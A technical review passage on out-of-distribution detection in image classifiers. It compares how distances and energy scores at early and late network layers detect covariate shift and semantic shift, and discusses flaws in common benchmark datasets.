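# Covariate shift and semantic shift: which network layers' distances detect each

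## The two kinds of shift and how distance is measured at a layer

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means telling whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. Inputs from the same distribution are in-distribution (ID). The task matters because, as Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, deep networks always return a prediction, sometimes a confident one, even for nonsense. Distance-based detectors, a large family, record the network's activations for a new input at some layer and compute how far they lie from the activations of the training data. The choice of layer affects the result. A common view is that distances at layers near the input respond to changes in appearance, while distances at layers near the output respond to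 unfamiliar kinds of object.

Suppose a classifier is trained to tell buses from cars using photographs taken in clear weather. After deployment, it receives photographs of a bus in fog, a bicycle on a clear day, and a bicycle in fog. A good classifier would still correctly label the foggy bus "bus". It has no correct label for either bicycle, because it can only output "bus" or "car".

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

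Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its label, with subscripts for training and test data. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give the usual definitions. Under covariate shift the images change but the rule linking image to label does not:

$$p_{tr}(x) \neq p_{te}(x), \qquad p_{tr}(y|x) = p_{te}(y|x)$$

Under semantic shift the training and test label sets have no member in common:

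$$Y_{tr} \cap Y_{te} = \emptyset$$

The foggy bus shows covariate shift, the clear-day bicycle shows semantic shift, and the foggy bicycle shows both. Fog is a realistic example. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists several causes of covariate shift, including more rain or fog than the designers anticipated, blurred cameras, and a model trained on daytime images but used at night.

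Definitions of semantic shift vary more. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any change in $p(y|x)$, whether or not $p(x)$ also changes. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a change in $p(y)$ large enough to introduce new classes. Hodge, Paterson and Habli also count redefining an existing label as semantic shift. The version with disjoint label sets is the easiest to turn into a test set, since it only requires comparing two lists of class names.

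A detector can't use these formulas directly, because at test time it receives only $x$, without labels, and both bicycles and fog change $p(x)$. It can therefore separate the two shifts only if they move the network's activations differently.

*Generalized ODIN* (2020) separated the two kinds of shift using DomainNet, a collection of images of 345 classes in six visual styles. It split the classes into halves A and B and treated photographs of the A classes as in-distribution. Photographs of B classes therefore had only a semantic shift, sketches of A classes had only a change of style, and sketches of B classes had both. Across the four detectors compared, sketches of B classes were the easiest to detect and photographs of B classes were the hardest.

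Two shifts together may be easier to detect than one, but the evidence is mixed. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treated both shifts as matters of degree and graded subsets of ImageNet-21K, a very large labelled image collection, along each. Most detectors gained nearly 40% in AUROC (a measure of detection accuracy, explained below) between the smallest semantic shift and the largest. They did best when a large semantic shift came with a *small* covariate shift, so adding fog to a picture of a bicycle may or may not make it easier to flag as a new class.

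### The line depends on the task

Suppose a classifier whose only classes are "dog" and "vehicle" is shown a cat. By the label-set definition this is a semantic shift, because "cat" is not one of the labels. But the classifier could have separated its training classes without learning anything specific to dogs. It may in effect distinguish animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is a new-looking member of a class it has learned. Yang and colleagues, who give this example, call such a case a semantically-grounded covariate shift. To avoid such cases in their ImageNet-OOD dataset, they identified the most general categories the classifier could have learned and chose new classes outside them.

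The ambiguity affects how to interpret a layer's distances. If the cat is close to the dogs at the last layer, the result is a missed detection under one description of the task and correct generalisation under the other.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines the two kinds of shift by whether the attributes that change determine the class label. In its model, a hidden variable $z$ generates both an image and a set of attributes, such as colour or the shape of a bird's beak. The semantic attributes $Y_S$ determine the class label, while the covariate attributes $Y_C$ can vary without changing it. Semantic shift means $p_{te}(Y_S) \neq p_{tr}(Y_S)$, and covariate shift means $p_{te}(Y_C) \neq p_{tr}(Y_C)$. In the paper's example of a vehicle's perception system trained on cars by day, a bicycle changes the semantic attributes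 and nightfall changes the covariate ones.

Whether an attribute is covariate or semantic depends on the task. Colour is a covariate attribute for a classifier of cars and often a semantic one for a classifier of bird species. The cat problem remains, but it can be stated more precisely as the question of which attributes determine the label. A training set of only dogs and vehicles doesn't settle that question, because many different functions from attributes to labels fit the data equally well.

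Wang, Vaze and Han also expect, based on their definition, that a trained network should react differently to changes in $Y_S$ and $Y_C$, because training pushes a classifier to respond to $Y_S$ and ignore $Y_C$. That is one reason to look for a difference between layers.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Benchmarks for OOD detection mostly test for new classes. Their near-OOD test sets closely resemble the training data, while their far-OOD sets hardly resemble it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), whose *OpenOOD* benchmark is widely used, describe near-OOD sets as having only a semantic shift and far-OOD sets as also having an obvious covariate shift.

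The added shift comes from how people assemble the data. *MultiOOD* (2024) describes the two usual methods. One is to split the classes of a single dataset, train on some and hold out the rest. The same cameras and collectors produced both parts, so only the classes differ. The other is to use a second dataset with different classes, which also brings in that dataset's image style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle), typical far-OOD sets are handwritten digits, house numbers from street photographs (the SVHN dataset), close-ups of textures, and scenes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that these differ from CIFAR-10 in low-level image statistics as well as in meaning, which makes them easier to detect.

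So a high score on a far-OOD set is weak evidence that a detector recognises new classes, because it may be responding to the style alone. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for a clear ranking by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. A "far" set in that benchmark is therefore one that existing detectors did well on, and the label doesn't show which kind of shift made it easy.

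### What a layer holds

A deep network is a chain of functions called layers, each taking the previous one's output, with early layers close to the input and late layers close to the output. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. The penultimate layer produces the last features before the logits, which are the classifier's raw class scores.

In a convolutional network, the type used in much of the work on images, a layer consists of channels. Each channel applies one small filter at every position in the image, producing a grid of responses. A layer with $C$ channels and grids of height $H$ and width $W$ outputs $C \times H \times W$ numbers. Detectors rarely use these numbers directly. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues explain that the raw grid has too many dimensions and is overly sensitive to translation, so moving a bus slightly to the left would change many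 of the numbers without changing anything of interest.

The standard remedy is spatial averaging, which replaces each channel's grid $A_j$ by its mean:

$$f_j(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{w=1}^{W} A_j[h,w]$$

The layer then yields one vector with one entry per channel. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a common small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. In this network, the vector has 128 entries at the layer2 stage and 512 at layer4, the last stage.

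Averaging a channel over its positions nearly erases small local anomalies but fully preserves changes that cover the whole image, such as haze. On a 16 by 16 grid, a strong response at a single position moves the mean by only 1/256 of its height. Yahiaoui and colleagues instead keep each channel's minimum, maximum and fraction of active positions. The choice of summary can therefore affect which shifts a layer appears to detect.

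### Two distances

Given a vector $f_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$, a detector needs a layer score, a single number saying how unusual the vector is. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far it lies from the nearest class mean, scaled by how much the training features vary in each direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, brought it into wide use for deep networks. From $N$ training images, $N_c$ of them in class $c$, they compute a mean for each class and one covariance matrix that all classes share:

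$$\mu_{\ell,c} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f_\ell(x_i), \qquad \Sigma_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(f_\ell(x_i)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)\big(f_\ell(x_i)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)^\top$$

The distance is then

$$D_\ell(x) = \min_c \sqrt{\big(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)^\top \Sigma_\ell^{-1}\big(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)}$$

(Lee and colleagues omit the square root and flip the sign, so that a high score means an ordinary input. The ranking is the same in reverse.)

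Their reason for sharing the covariance is theoretical. If each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes have the same covariance, the resulting class probabilities take exactly the form of a softmax classifier, the usual last step of such networks. Sharing also helps in practice because a covariance matrix over 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries to estimate, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class.

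The theoretical argument concerns the penultimate layer because the softmax classifier takes its input from there. It doesn't show that features at an early layer cluster by class. If the class means at that layer are close together relative to the spread, the distance mostly measures how far an image is from training images in general. Even at the penultimate layer, the Gaussian assumption is doubtful. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a standard normality test on the features of each class, and the features failed it.

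They proposed a distance with no assumption about shape. It stores the training features and measures how far the new input lies from its $k$-th closest neighbour among them:

$$r_k(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad z(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert_2}$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest stored vector. With $k$ above 1 (they used 50 for CIFAR-10), a single stray training image cannot make an odd input look ordinary. The nearest-neighbour method needs more storage than the Mahalanobis method because it keeps a vector for every training image, rather than one mean per class and one matrix.

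An invented example shows how the two behave. An early layer has two channels, the second of which responds to contrast. The average bus lies at (4, 3) and the average car at (10, 3). Both classes have a variance of 4 in the first channel and 0.25 in the second, with no correlation between the channels. Fog lowers contrast, so the foggy bus lies at (4, 1). Its squared Mahalanobis distance from the bus mean is $0^2/4 + (-2)^2/0.25 = 16$, so the distance is 4. The clear-day bicycle has normal contrast and lies at (6, 3). Its squared distance is $2^2/4 + 0 = 1$, so the distance is 1. Both images are 2 units from the bus mean in Euclidean distance, but the foggy bus has the larger Mahalanobis distance because training images vary much less in the second channel than in the first. For the nearest-neighbour column, the closest training buses lie at (3, 3) and (5, 3), no car is closer, $k = 1$,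 and the vectors are not rescaled.

| Input | Features | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus in fog | (4, 1) | 4.00 | 2.24 |
| Bicycle, clear day | (6, 3) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bicycle in fog | (6, 1) | 4.12 | 2.24 |

At this layer, the distance is much larger for the foggy bus than for the clear-day bicycle. It is only slightly larger for a bicycle in fog than for a bus in fog, so the layer's distance in effect detects fog.

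The rescaling in Sun, Ming and colleagues' method can also affect what the distance detects, because dividing a vector by its length keeps only its direction. The foggy bus at (4, 1) points almost the same way as the average car at (10, 3), so after rescaling they are only about 0.05 apart. A distance that detected the fog before rescaling might miss it afterward.

### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

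A detector flags an input as OOD when its layer score exceeds a threshold. Practitioners typically set the threshold using ID data alone, so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and wrongly flags the other 5%.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID at that threshold, so lower is better. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more unusual score than a randomly chosen ID input. An AUROC of 100% means perfect separation, 50% is no better than guessing, and a value below 50% means that OOD inputs tend to look more ordinary than ID inputs.

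Continuing the example, suppose four ordinary photographs of buses and cars have Mahalanobis distances of 0.5, 0.8, 1.5 and 3. The clear-day bicycle, at 1.00, exceeds two of the four, and the foggy bicycle exceeds all of them. A bicycle therefore has the larger distance in six of the eight pairs, which gives an AUROC of 75% for detecting new classes. Taken separately, the clear-day bicycle scores 50%, which is chance, and the foggy one scores 100%, so the above-chance result is due entirely to fog. High scores on far-OOD test sets can likewise come from covariate shift rather than from new classes.

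With a threshold of 3.5, the detector would accept the four ordinary photographs and the clear-day bicycle, and reject the foggy bus. Whether rejecting the bus is an error depends on what the detector is for. Benchmarks usually treat covariate-shifted images of known classes as ID, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues do, because the classifier should label them.

Papers differ on which group counts as "positive". Sun and colleagues use ID inputs, which gives the FPR95 just described. Zhang, Yang and colleagues use OOD inputs, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags as OOD when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but FPR95 figures are not comparable between them.

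A fair comparison of layers has to use the same distance at each one, because the choice of distance can matter as much as the choice of layer. With one CIFAR-10 network, Sun, Ming and colleagues reported an average FPR95 of 29.15% for nearest neighbours and 37.94% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance was much better on the house numbers of SVHN (9.24% against 27.97%) but much worse on Places365, a set of scene photographs (83.50% against 47.84%).

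### The claim under test

Ray joins features from two stages of ResNet-18 because layer2 "is known to capture texture and domain shifts", while layer4 captures semantic content. This is the common view, and similar reasoning supports other recent detectors. *MM++* (2026) starts from the premise that networks encode information in a hierarchy, from low-level features to high-level meaning, and that deeper layers progressively suppress nuisance variation, such as lighting, which does not affect the correct label. *TrustMix* (2026) averages Mahalanobis distances over a network's blocks because, in deeper architectures, this gave a better OOD signal than the last layer alone.

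The usual reason for the claim is that features grow more abstract with depth, and there is good evidence that they do. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) traced where different concepts appear in CLIP ViT-B/16, a network trained to match images with text. Across eight datasets, colours and textures peaked in layers 2 to 5, and objects and activities in layers 9 to 12.

Wang and colleagues looked at shifted inputs themselves. They trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the largest activation at each of its four stages. For images of the other six classes, the early stages looked much the same as for familiar images, and a difference appeared only later. SVHN house numbers produced very different activations in the early stages, as the claim predicts. At later stages, though, their activations moved back towards those of familiar images. House numbers are new classes as well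 as a new style, so the late stages should have stood out too. (A largest activation is also not a distance, so this is indirect evidence for either half of the claim.)

A layer can encode textures even if distance at that layer misses some texture changes or also responds to other changes. Late layers compute their output entirely from early ones, so whatever distinguishes a bicycle from a bus must already be present near the input in some form, even if averaging and a crude distance hide it. A disturbance from fog also carries through to later layers unless they remove it. Training teaches a network to ignore the nuisance variation in its training images, but training only on images from clear days doesn't teach it to ignore fog.

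Not all covariate shifts are low-level, either. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) distinguishes blur, which mainly affects low-level features, from elastic distortion, which bends the shapes in an image and impairs higher-level features. If this is right, the rule "early layers for covariate shift" is too broad, and the best layer will depend on the kind of covariate shift.

To test the simplest form of the claim, an experimenter can keep the network and the distance fixed and compute AUROC at every layer, once for known classes under changed conditions and once for new classes under the old conditions. If the claim is right, AUROC should be highest near the input for the foggy buses and near the output for the clear-day bicycles.

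## The first multi-layer detectors on small images

In 2018, Lee and colleagues computed AUROC at successive blocks of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and found that early blocks often did better than the last one. Their OOD images came from other datasets and differed in both class and appearance, so the results don't show which kind of shift each block detected. They then built a detector that adds up distances from every block, which became a standard baseline for later papers.

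### Lee and colleagues' algorithm

The detector works on a classifier that is already trained. Lee and colleagues used a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet (a convolutional network whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers). They took features at the end of every block, a block being a small group of layers. At each block, the method stores the class means and shared covariance matrix described earlier. It then scores a new image $x$ as follows:

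1. At block $\ell$, find the class whose mean is closest in Mahalanobis distance.
2. Work out how the squared distance to that mean depends on each pixel, and shift every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces the distance.
3. Pass the altered image $\hat{x}$ through the network and measure the squared distance to the closest class mean again.
4. Do this at every block and add up the results, giving each block a weight $\alpha_\ell$.

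In symbols, with $D_\ell$ the Mahalanobis distance defined above,

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D_\ell^2(x)\big), \qquad M_\ell(x) = -D_\ell^2(\hat{x}), \qquad S(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$$

A high $S(x)$ means an ordinary image.

Step 2 may look odd, since it makes every image look more ordinary, including the OOD ones. It helps only if ID images move further than OOD images do. For a small $\varepsilon$,

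$$D_\ell^2(\hat{x}) \approx D_\ell^2(x) - \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x D_\ell^2(x) \rVert_1$$

so the step subtracts an amount that depends on how sensitive the distance is to the pixels. The perturbed score therefore combines two measurements: how far away the image is, and how quickly small pixel changes would bring it closer.

Lee and colleagues set the weights by logistic regression, which models the probability that an image is ID:

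$$P(\mathrm{ID}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-b-\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)\big)}$$

They expected the regression to give a block that doesn't help a weight near zero, so that it wouldn't distort the sum. But the regression needs examples of both ID and OOD images. For each pair of ID and OOD datasets, they set aside 1,000 images for validation, taking the OOD images from the same dataset they later tested on. They also used these images to choose $\varepsilon$ from eleven values between 0 and 0.2.

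### What the extra layers added on SVHN

The paper breaks down the detector's performance for one pair of datasets, with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN, a set of house-number images, as OOD. The detection rate is the share of SVHN images that the ResNet detector flags when its threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, so it equals 100% minus FPR95.

| Layers | Input perturbation | Detection rate | AUROC |
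|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | No | 54.51% | 93.92% |
| Last only | Yes | 92.26% | 98.30% |
| All | No | 91.45% | 98.37% |
| All | Yes | 96.42% | 99.14% |

For comparison, the usual baseline, which scores each image by the classifier's highest class probability, detected 32.47%. ODIN, a slightly earlier detector that applies a similar perturbation but computes its score from the output probabilities, detected 86.55%.

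Perturbing the input and using only the last layer did just as well as adding the early layers, which raised detection from 54.51% to 91.45%. That rise is therefore not strong evidence that early layers hold information the last layer has lost. The last layer still held enough information to detect most house numbers, at least in the way its distance depends on the pixels. Once the input was perturbed, adding the other layers gained only about four percentage points.

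Nor can this test show which kind of shift the early layers detected, since house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in both class and style.

### Early layers on new objects and scenes

Lee and colleagues report that low-level features gave better scores than the final ones on two other datasets, TinyImageNet and LSUN. TinyImageNet is a collection of shrunken ImageNet photographs in 200 classes, and LSUN contains photographs of scenes such as rooms and buildings. Both contain ordinary colour photographs, like CIFAR-10, so the obvious difference is in what they show. These results are harder to reconcile with the common view that late layers detect new classes, because late layers should then have done best here. Lee and colleagues suggest that low-level features carry more information specific to the input.

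In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) dropped the late layers altogether. Their detector is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around a set of points without any examples from outside it. For each training image, they averaged the absolute activations in each channel of a single layer, then trained the detector on these averages. The detector classifies images that fall far enough outside the boundary as OOD.

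To choose the layer, they trained one such machine at every layer and measured how well each separated the ID test images from an OOD dataset. In a 44-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, layer 13 was best for TinyImageNet, LSUN, SVHN and iSUN (another set of scene photographs). The best layer depended on the network and the training data. It was layer 9 for the same type of ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and the second convolutional layer for VGG-16, an older design, trained on CIFAR-10.

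"Early" does not describe layer 13 well. The usual 44-layer ResNet for CIFAR images has 21 residual blocks, so if each "residual layer" in the paper is one block, layer 13 is a little past the middle. The VGG-16 layers, however, are close to the input.

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the detector at layer 13 accepted 7.93% of TinyImageNet images and 2.49% of LSUN images as in-distribution, without input perturbation. The detector using Mahalanobis distance near the output accepted 68.38% and 63.53%, even with perturbation. The gap was much smaller on VGG-16, where the two detectors accepted 25.6% and 31.76% of TinyImageNet images, respectively. These comparisons change both the detector and the layer, so the search over layers, which uses the same kind of detector throughout, is better evidence about depth.

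Abdelzad and colleagues attribute the result to training, which teaches a classifier's late layers to separate the training classes from each other, but not necessarily to separate the training data as a whole from other data. Their plots of the ResNet's features are consistent with this explanation. At the penultimate layer, CIFAR-10 images form ten small clusters, and TinyImageNet images form a large cluster of their own. Adding LSUN images makes the CIFAR-10 and OOD images much harder to separate at this layer. At the selected layer, CIFAR-10 images form a single cluster, and the OOD images fall outside it.

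This explanation is plausible, but some of the late layers' disadvantage could come from the choice of detector. A one-class support vector machine doesn't use class labels, so at a late layer its boundary has to enclose ten separate clusters, whereas Mahalanobis distance uses a separate mean for each cluster.

The common view is wrong for these datasets if the earlier layers were responding to the new objects and scenes. If they were instead responding to some difference in how the images look, the results fit the common view quite well, and the mistake was to treat TinyImageNet and LSUN as tests of semantic shift.

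### Resizing artefacts

CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels. Photographs from LSUN and ImageNet are much larger, so researchers have to shrink them before giving them to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Lee and colleagues, like many other researchers, used shrunken versions released with ODIN.

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, reported that these files contain artefacts from an incorrect resizing procedure. They show examples in the supplement to *CSI*, where the images have visible artificial noise. To find out how much this matters, they built a detector with no neural network in it. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

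$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \mathrm{neighbours}} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2^2$$

and scores an image by how far this total lies from the average over the training images. A noisy image has large differences between neighbours and so gets a large total. The score has no access to what the image shows beyond this one number.

They also made new versions of both datasets with a standard resizing function. The table gives AUROC for the pixel score and for two trained networks, with CIFAR-10 as ID. One is an ordinary classifier scored by its highest class probability. The other was trained without class labels to predict how far an image had been rotated.

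| OOD set | Pixel score | Ordinary classifier | Rotation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original files | 95.70% | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| LSUN, new files | 44.13% | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet, original files | 90.53% | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet, new files | 52.76% | 87.4% | 83.2% |

The pixel score beat the ordinary classifier on both datasets with the original files, but was close to chance or worse with the new ones. So a detector could do very well on the original files without recognising any new objects or scenes, and an early convolutional layer can readily detect differences between neighbouring pixels.

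The new files differ in their choice of pictures as well as in the resizing, so some of the drop could come from the pictures. For LSUN, Tack and colleagues drew fresh images from the training set. For ImageNet, they drew from 26 classes instead of 200, after leaving out four that overlap with CIFAR-10. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) isolates the resizing better by testing detectors on LSUN images shrunk in different ways. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps only one pixel from each small region, which turns fine detail into jagged edges and speckle. It produced the images most like the original LSUN files, and existing detectors had unusually low false-positive rates on them. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) also reports unintended artefacts in the released files.

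The cropped versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN from the same source had a different problem from the resized ones. In *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) found that the cropped images have a black frame two pixels wide, which takes up 240 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32-by-32 image.

TinyImageNet has another flaw as a test of new classes. Ahmed and Courville (2019) point out in *Detecting semantic anomalies* that it shares dogs, cats, frogs and birds with CIFAR-10. A detector that flags a TinyImageNet dog is responding to a change in appearance, because the network was trained on dogs. They recommend using a held-out class of the training dataset as the OOD set, so that the training and OOD images have been processed the same way.

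Covariate shift is therefore the most likely explanation for much of what the early layers detected in Lee and colleagues' experiments. This is still an inference, because Tack and colleagues' comparisons don't include the Mahalanobis detector. Recomputing Lee and colleagues' layer-by-layer curves on the corrected files would test it directly. The ordinary classifier's scores, which come from the very end of the network, fell by only 3.2 points on LSUN and 0.9 on ImageNet when the artefacts were removed, which gives some indication of what the recomputed curves might show.

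The case against Abdelzad and colleagues' result is weaker. They don't say how they downsampled TinyImageNet or whether their LSUN and iSUN images came from the ODIN files. Layer 13 was also the best for SVHN, which isn't one of the faulty datasets. But SVHN's house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in simple pixel statistics, and Tack and colleagues' pixel score reached 85.88% on them, so SVHN doesn't isolate the effect of new classes either.

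### Tuning on OOD samples

Lee and colleagues' results have another weakness, which better images would not fix. They fitted their regression's weights on samples from the same OOD dataset they tested on. The individual images were different, but the detector was still tuned to the kind of unusual input in the test. In deployment, nobody can supply labelled examples of future unusual inputs for this tuning.

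In the bus and bicycle example, suppose the distance at an early layer is 1 for any clear-day photograph and 4 for any foggy one, while the distance at a late layer is 1 for buses and cars and 3 for bicycles. A regression fitted on foggy buses puts its weight on the early layer, so it detects other foggy buses but accepts a clear-day bicycle, whose early-layer distance is 1. A regression fitted on clear-day bicycles puts its weight on the late layer, so it detects other bicycles but accepts foggy buses. Refitting the weights for each test set would give two perfect scores, although neither detector can handle both cases. Abdelzad and colleagues make this objection to Lee and colleagues' method, which trains $n$ different regressions for $n$ OOD datasets.

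Tuning on OOD samples also makes artefacts more damaging. If every LSUN image in the validation set has the same resizing noise, the regression will give more weight to layers that respond to that noise, and the detector will score well on test images that share it.

Lee and colleagues partly recognized this problem and also tuned the detector without OOD data, using adversarial images, which are ID images with small changes designed to make the classifier fail. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detection rate fell only slightly on LSUN (98.9% to 98.1%) and TinyImageNet (97.1% to 95.5%), but it fell from 96.4% to 75.8% on SVHN. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the drops were larger, from 90.9% to 56.6% on LSUN and from 91.9% to 41.9% on SVHN. They conclude that the adversarially tuned detector still outperforms ODIN tuned on real OOD samples, but ODIN did better on SVHN with the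 CIFAR-100 network, at 62.7%.

SVHN had the largest drop in all four networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. This may be because the adversarial changes resemble fine pixel noise, so weights that suit them would also suit the noisy LSUN and TinyImageNet images, but not SVHN's house numbers. That can't fully explain the results, because LSUN also had a large drop with the CIFAR-100 ResNet.

Abdelzad and colleagues chose a single layer, which leaves much less room for overfitting than fitting a weight for every block. They used TinyImageNet to choose the layer for their CIFAR networks and kept it for all the other OOD sets. They also found that four datasets agreed on layer 13, which is a useful check. But the choice still relied on OOD data, and they made it using the same CIFAR test images on which they later reported results. Agreement between datasets is also weaker evidence if the datasets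 share a flaw. If three sets of shrunken photographs all carried resizing noise, using any of them would favor a layer that is good at detecting that noise.

Techapanurak and colleagues adopted a stricter test from Shafaei and colleagues, in which a detector is tuned on one OOD dataset and measured on all the others, and this is repeated with each dataset in turn. Shafaei and colleagues had concluded from such tests that no existing method was ready for use. The procedure prevents a detector from gaining an advantage by seeing images from the test set during tuning. But the detector can still benefit from an artefact that the tuning and test sets share, so the datasets also need to be clean and varied.

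Other researchers stopped using the weights. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) note in *No True State-of-the-Art?* that the weights depend on OOD samples, and they measure Mahalanobis distance only at the penultimate layer. Without tuning on OOD data, this method beat ODIN on 12 of 16 pairs of datasets. With a tenth of the training data, it won on only 3, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix from few images. Their version is fairer than the original, but it leaves out the early layers. A low score for "Mahalanobis" in a later benchmark may therefore apply only to the penultimate layer, depending on which version the benchmark used.

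## Layer-by-layer detection of corruptions and of new classes

In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) tested how well each layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 detects each kind of shift. They used images from new classes for semantic shift and CIFAR-10-C for covariate shift. CIFAR-10-C consists of CIFAR-10 test images with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions.

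### Energy at a hidden layer

The score is the free energy, which other researchers had used only on the logits. For a layer $\ell$ with activations $a_{\ell,i}(x)$ and a constant $T$ called the temperature,

$$E_\ell(x) = -T\log\sum_i e^{a_{\ell,i}(x)/T}$$

A classifier that recognises an image usually gives one class a large logit, which makes the energy low, so high energy at the logits suggests an OOD image. Guglielmo and Masana apply the same formula to the outputs of hidden layers, where this reasoning no longer holds.

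Unlike a distance, energy measures how strongly a layer responds, regardless of which channels respond, because with $T = 1$ and $n$ activations, $-E_\ell$ lies between the largest activation and that activation plus $\log n$. The activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have an energy of about −3.05, although they are 4.24 apart. A bicycle that activates an unusual combination of channels at ordinary strength would have ordinary energy and possibly a large Mahalanobis distance. Distance may therefore work well at a layer where energy does badly.

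The sign of the energy score is also a problem, because at some layers OOD images had *lower* energy than ID images, and Guglielmo and Masana reported whichever direction gave the better result. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 30% into 70%, so no layer can appear worse than chance. This matters most if different corruptions move the energy in opposite directions. Suppose an early layer gets an AUROC of 80% on fog and 20% on noise. Choosing the sign separately for each gives 80% on both, but a detector with a fixed sign would average 50%. A distance avoids the problem because unusually weak and unusually strong activations both increase it.

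### The curves for new classes and corruptions

The tests on new classes used CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as near-OOD sets, and the usual datasets of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD sets. On average, the best layers were towards the later part of the network, but no single layer was best for every dataset.

The initial layers detected corruptions well, which Guglielmo and Masana attribute to features such as edges and local image statistics. Several layers throughout the network also detected them better than the logits did. The curves therefore support the common view that corruption is visible near the input, but only as a tendency, since layers further from the input detect it too. The corruption curve also averages over all corruption types, which could hide large differences between them.

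They also estimated how much a hidden layer could help by picking the best one for each test set, knowing which images were OOD. On SVHN, AUROC rose from 91.79% at the logits to 98.46% at the best hidden layer, but on CIFAR-100 it rose only from 86.36% to 88.23%. CIFAR-100 had the smallest gain of the six datasets, and its images look the most like CIFAR-10's, so some of the hidden layers' advantage on new classes may come from differences in appearance.

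Like Lee and colleagues' weights, this choice relies on OOD examples. Combining the energies of all the layers did not beat the logits on average. Because the procedure favors hidden layers, their losses to the logits are stronger evidence than their wins. For a vision transformer (a network that divides an image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them) trained on CIFAR-10, the best hidden layer reached 79.38% on near-OOD classes and the logits reached 90.91%. The logits also won on near-OOD classes for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, by 80.91% to 71.57%. With ImageNet as the training set, however, the transformer's best hidden layer beat its logits by 74.06% to 62.93%. So even on similar-looking new classes, whether the output beats the hidden layers depends on the network and the training data.

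### Differences between corruptions

Hidden layers beat the logits on all 19 types of corruption, but by very different amounts. These are some of the AUROC figures:

| Corruption | Logits | Best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.51% | 82.98% |
| Saturation | 57.47% | 90.97% |
| Fog | 71.30% | 96.70% |
| Elastic distortion | 73.24% | 87.36% |
| JPEG compression | 73.33% | 87.87% |
| Gaussian noise | 84.39% | 99.65% |
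| Glass blur | 85.77% | 88.45% |
| Contrast | 92.39% | 99.92% |

Detection from the logits was close to chance on brightness and saturation, perhaps because the network still recognised most of those images. Hidden layers separated noisy images from clean ones almost perfectly, but were less accurate on elastic distortion and glass blur, which displace parts of the image.

Guglielmo and Masana don't report which layer was best for each corruption, so their figures don't show whether distortions of shape are easier to detect at later layers. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* compares layers on a different task, detecting new classes when every image is corrupted. Noise harmed detection more at deeper layers, while motion blur and brightness harmed it more at earlier ones.

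### Activation statistics in ResNet-50

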